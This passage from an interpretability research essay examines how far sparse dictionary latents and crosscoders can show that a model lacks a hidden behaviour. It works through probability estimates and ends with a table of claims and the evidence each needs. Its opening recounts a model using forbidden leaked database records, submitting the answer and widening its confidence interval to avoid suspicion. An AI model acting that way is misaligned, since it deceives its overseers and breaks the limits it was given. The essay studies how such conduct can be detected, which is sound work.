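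Weaker claims of absence already appear in practice. In another Mythos Preview session, the model was told not to read certain database records, which contained the answer to its task. While debugging something else, it wrote an overly broad search that returned the answer. It then submitted the leaked value and widened the confidence interval to avoid suspicion. Anthropic reports that no concerning latents were active when the model wrote the search, and takes this to suggest that the access was accidental. Latents for cheating became active only after the answer appeared.

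How strongly the latents' inactivity counts against a deliberate search depends on how often they activate during deliberate searches. Suppose deliberate and accidental searches are equally likely beforehand, and the latents activate on 5% of accidental ones. If they activate on 80% of deliberate searches, their inactivity lowers the probability that the search was deliberate from 50% to 17%. If they activate on only 30%, it lowers the probability to 42%, which is hardly any evidence. Anthropic could estimate the activation rate for deliberate searches by running the same latents on sessions in which the model clearly meant to find forbidden records. The cheating latents became active later, which shows that they can respond to this subject, but not that they respond to an intention before the model acts on it.

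Training more dictionaries is a weak check for features that few dictionaries capture. If a share $q$ of dictionaries would contain a latent for the feature, $n$ independent ones all miss it with probability $(1-q)^n$. When 30% of dictionaries capture the feature, the chance that all of them miss it is 34% with three dictionaries and 4% with nine. When only 5% capture it, the chance with nine is still 63%. If the feature is absent, the analyst has no latent from which to estimate $q$. It could be zero for all dictionaries of that kind, for instance because the training text never contained the behaviour.

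Researchers can estimate how often a method misses hidden behaviours by planting known ones in models through training, then recording how often the method finds them. In the *Delta-Crosscoder* tests, standard crosscoders missed at least half of the planted behaviours. Even a method that finds every planted behaviour may do worse on behaviours that arose naturally.

One dictionary can't establish that a feature is missing from the model, however long it was trained. Even several dictionaries, trained on text that included the behaviour, can show only that they contain no latent of a kind the method usually finds. A supervised probe can look for the same information without relying on any latent, and behavioural tests directly measure what the model does.

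### Checks by claim

The table combines the published proposals with the arguments above. It is a synthesis, not a standard that any organisation has adopted.

| Claim | Evidence needed | Other dictionaries needed |
|---|---|---|
| These transcripts deserve a closer look | people read the flagged transcripts and a random sample of the others | none |
| This latent detects X | a latent and threshold fixed in advance; new examples, including similar text without X | none, but repeat the test after retraining |
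| This direction changes X | steering both ways at several strengths; control vectors; new prompts; the released version of the model | none |
| The model represents X as this unit | tests of detection and effect; matches in direction, activation and effect | 10 for a lower bound of 0.74, 59 for 0.95, if all contain a match |
| The model has no feature for X | training text that contains X; a known detection rate on planted cases; probes and behavioural tests | several, of different widths, and still only a limited claim |
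| Dictionaries of this kind agree on average | agreement in directions and activations, compared with chance | one or two |
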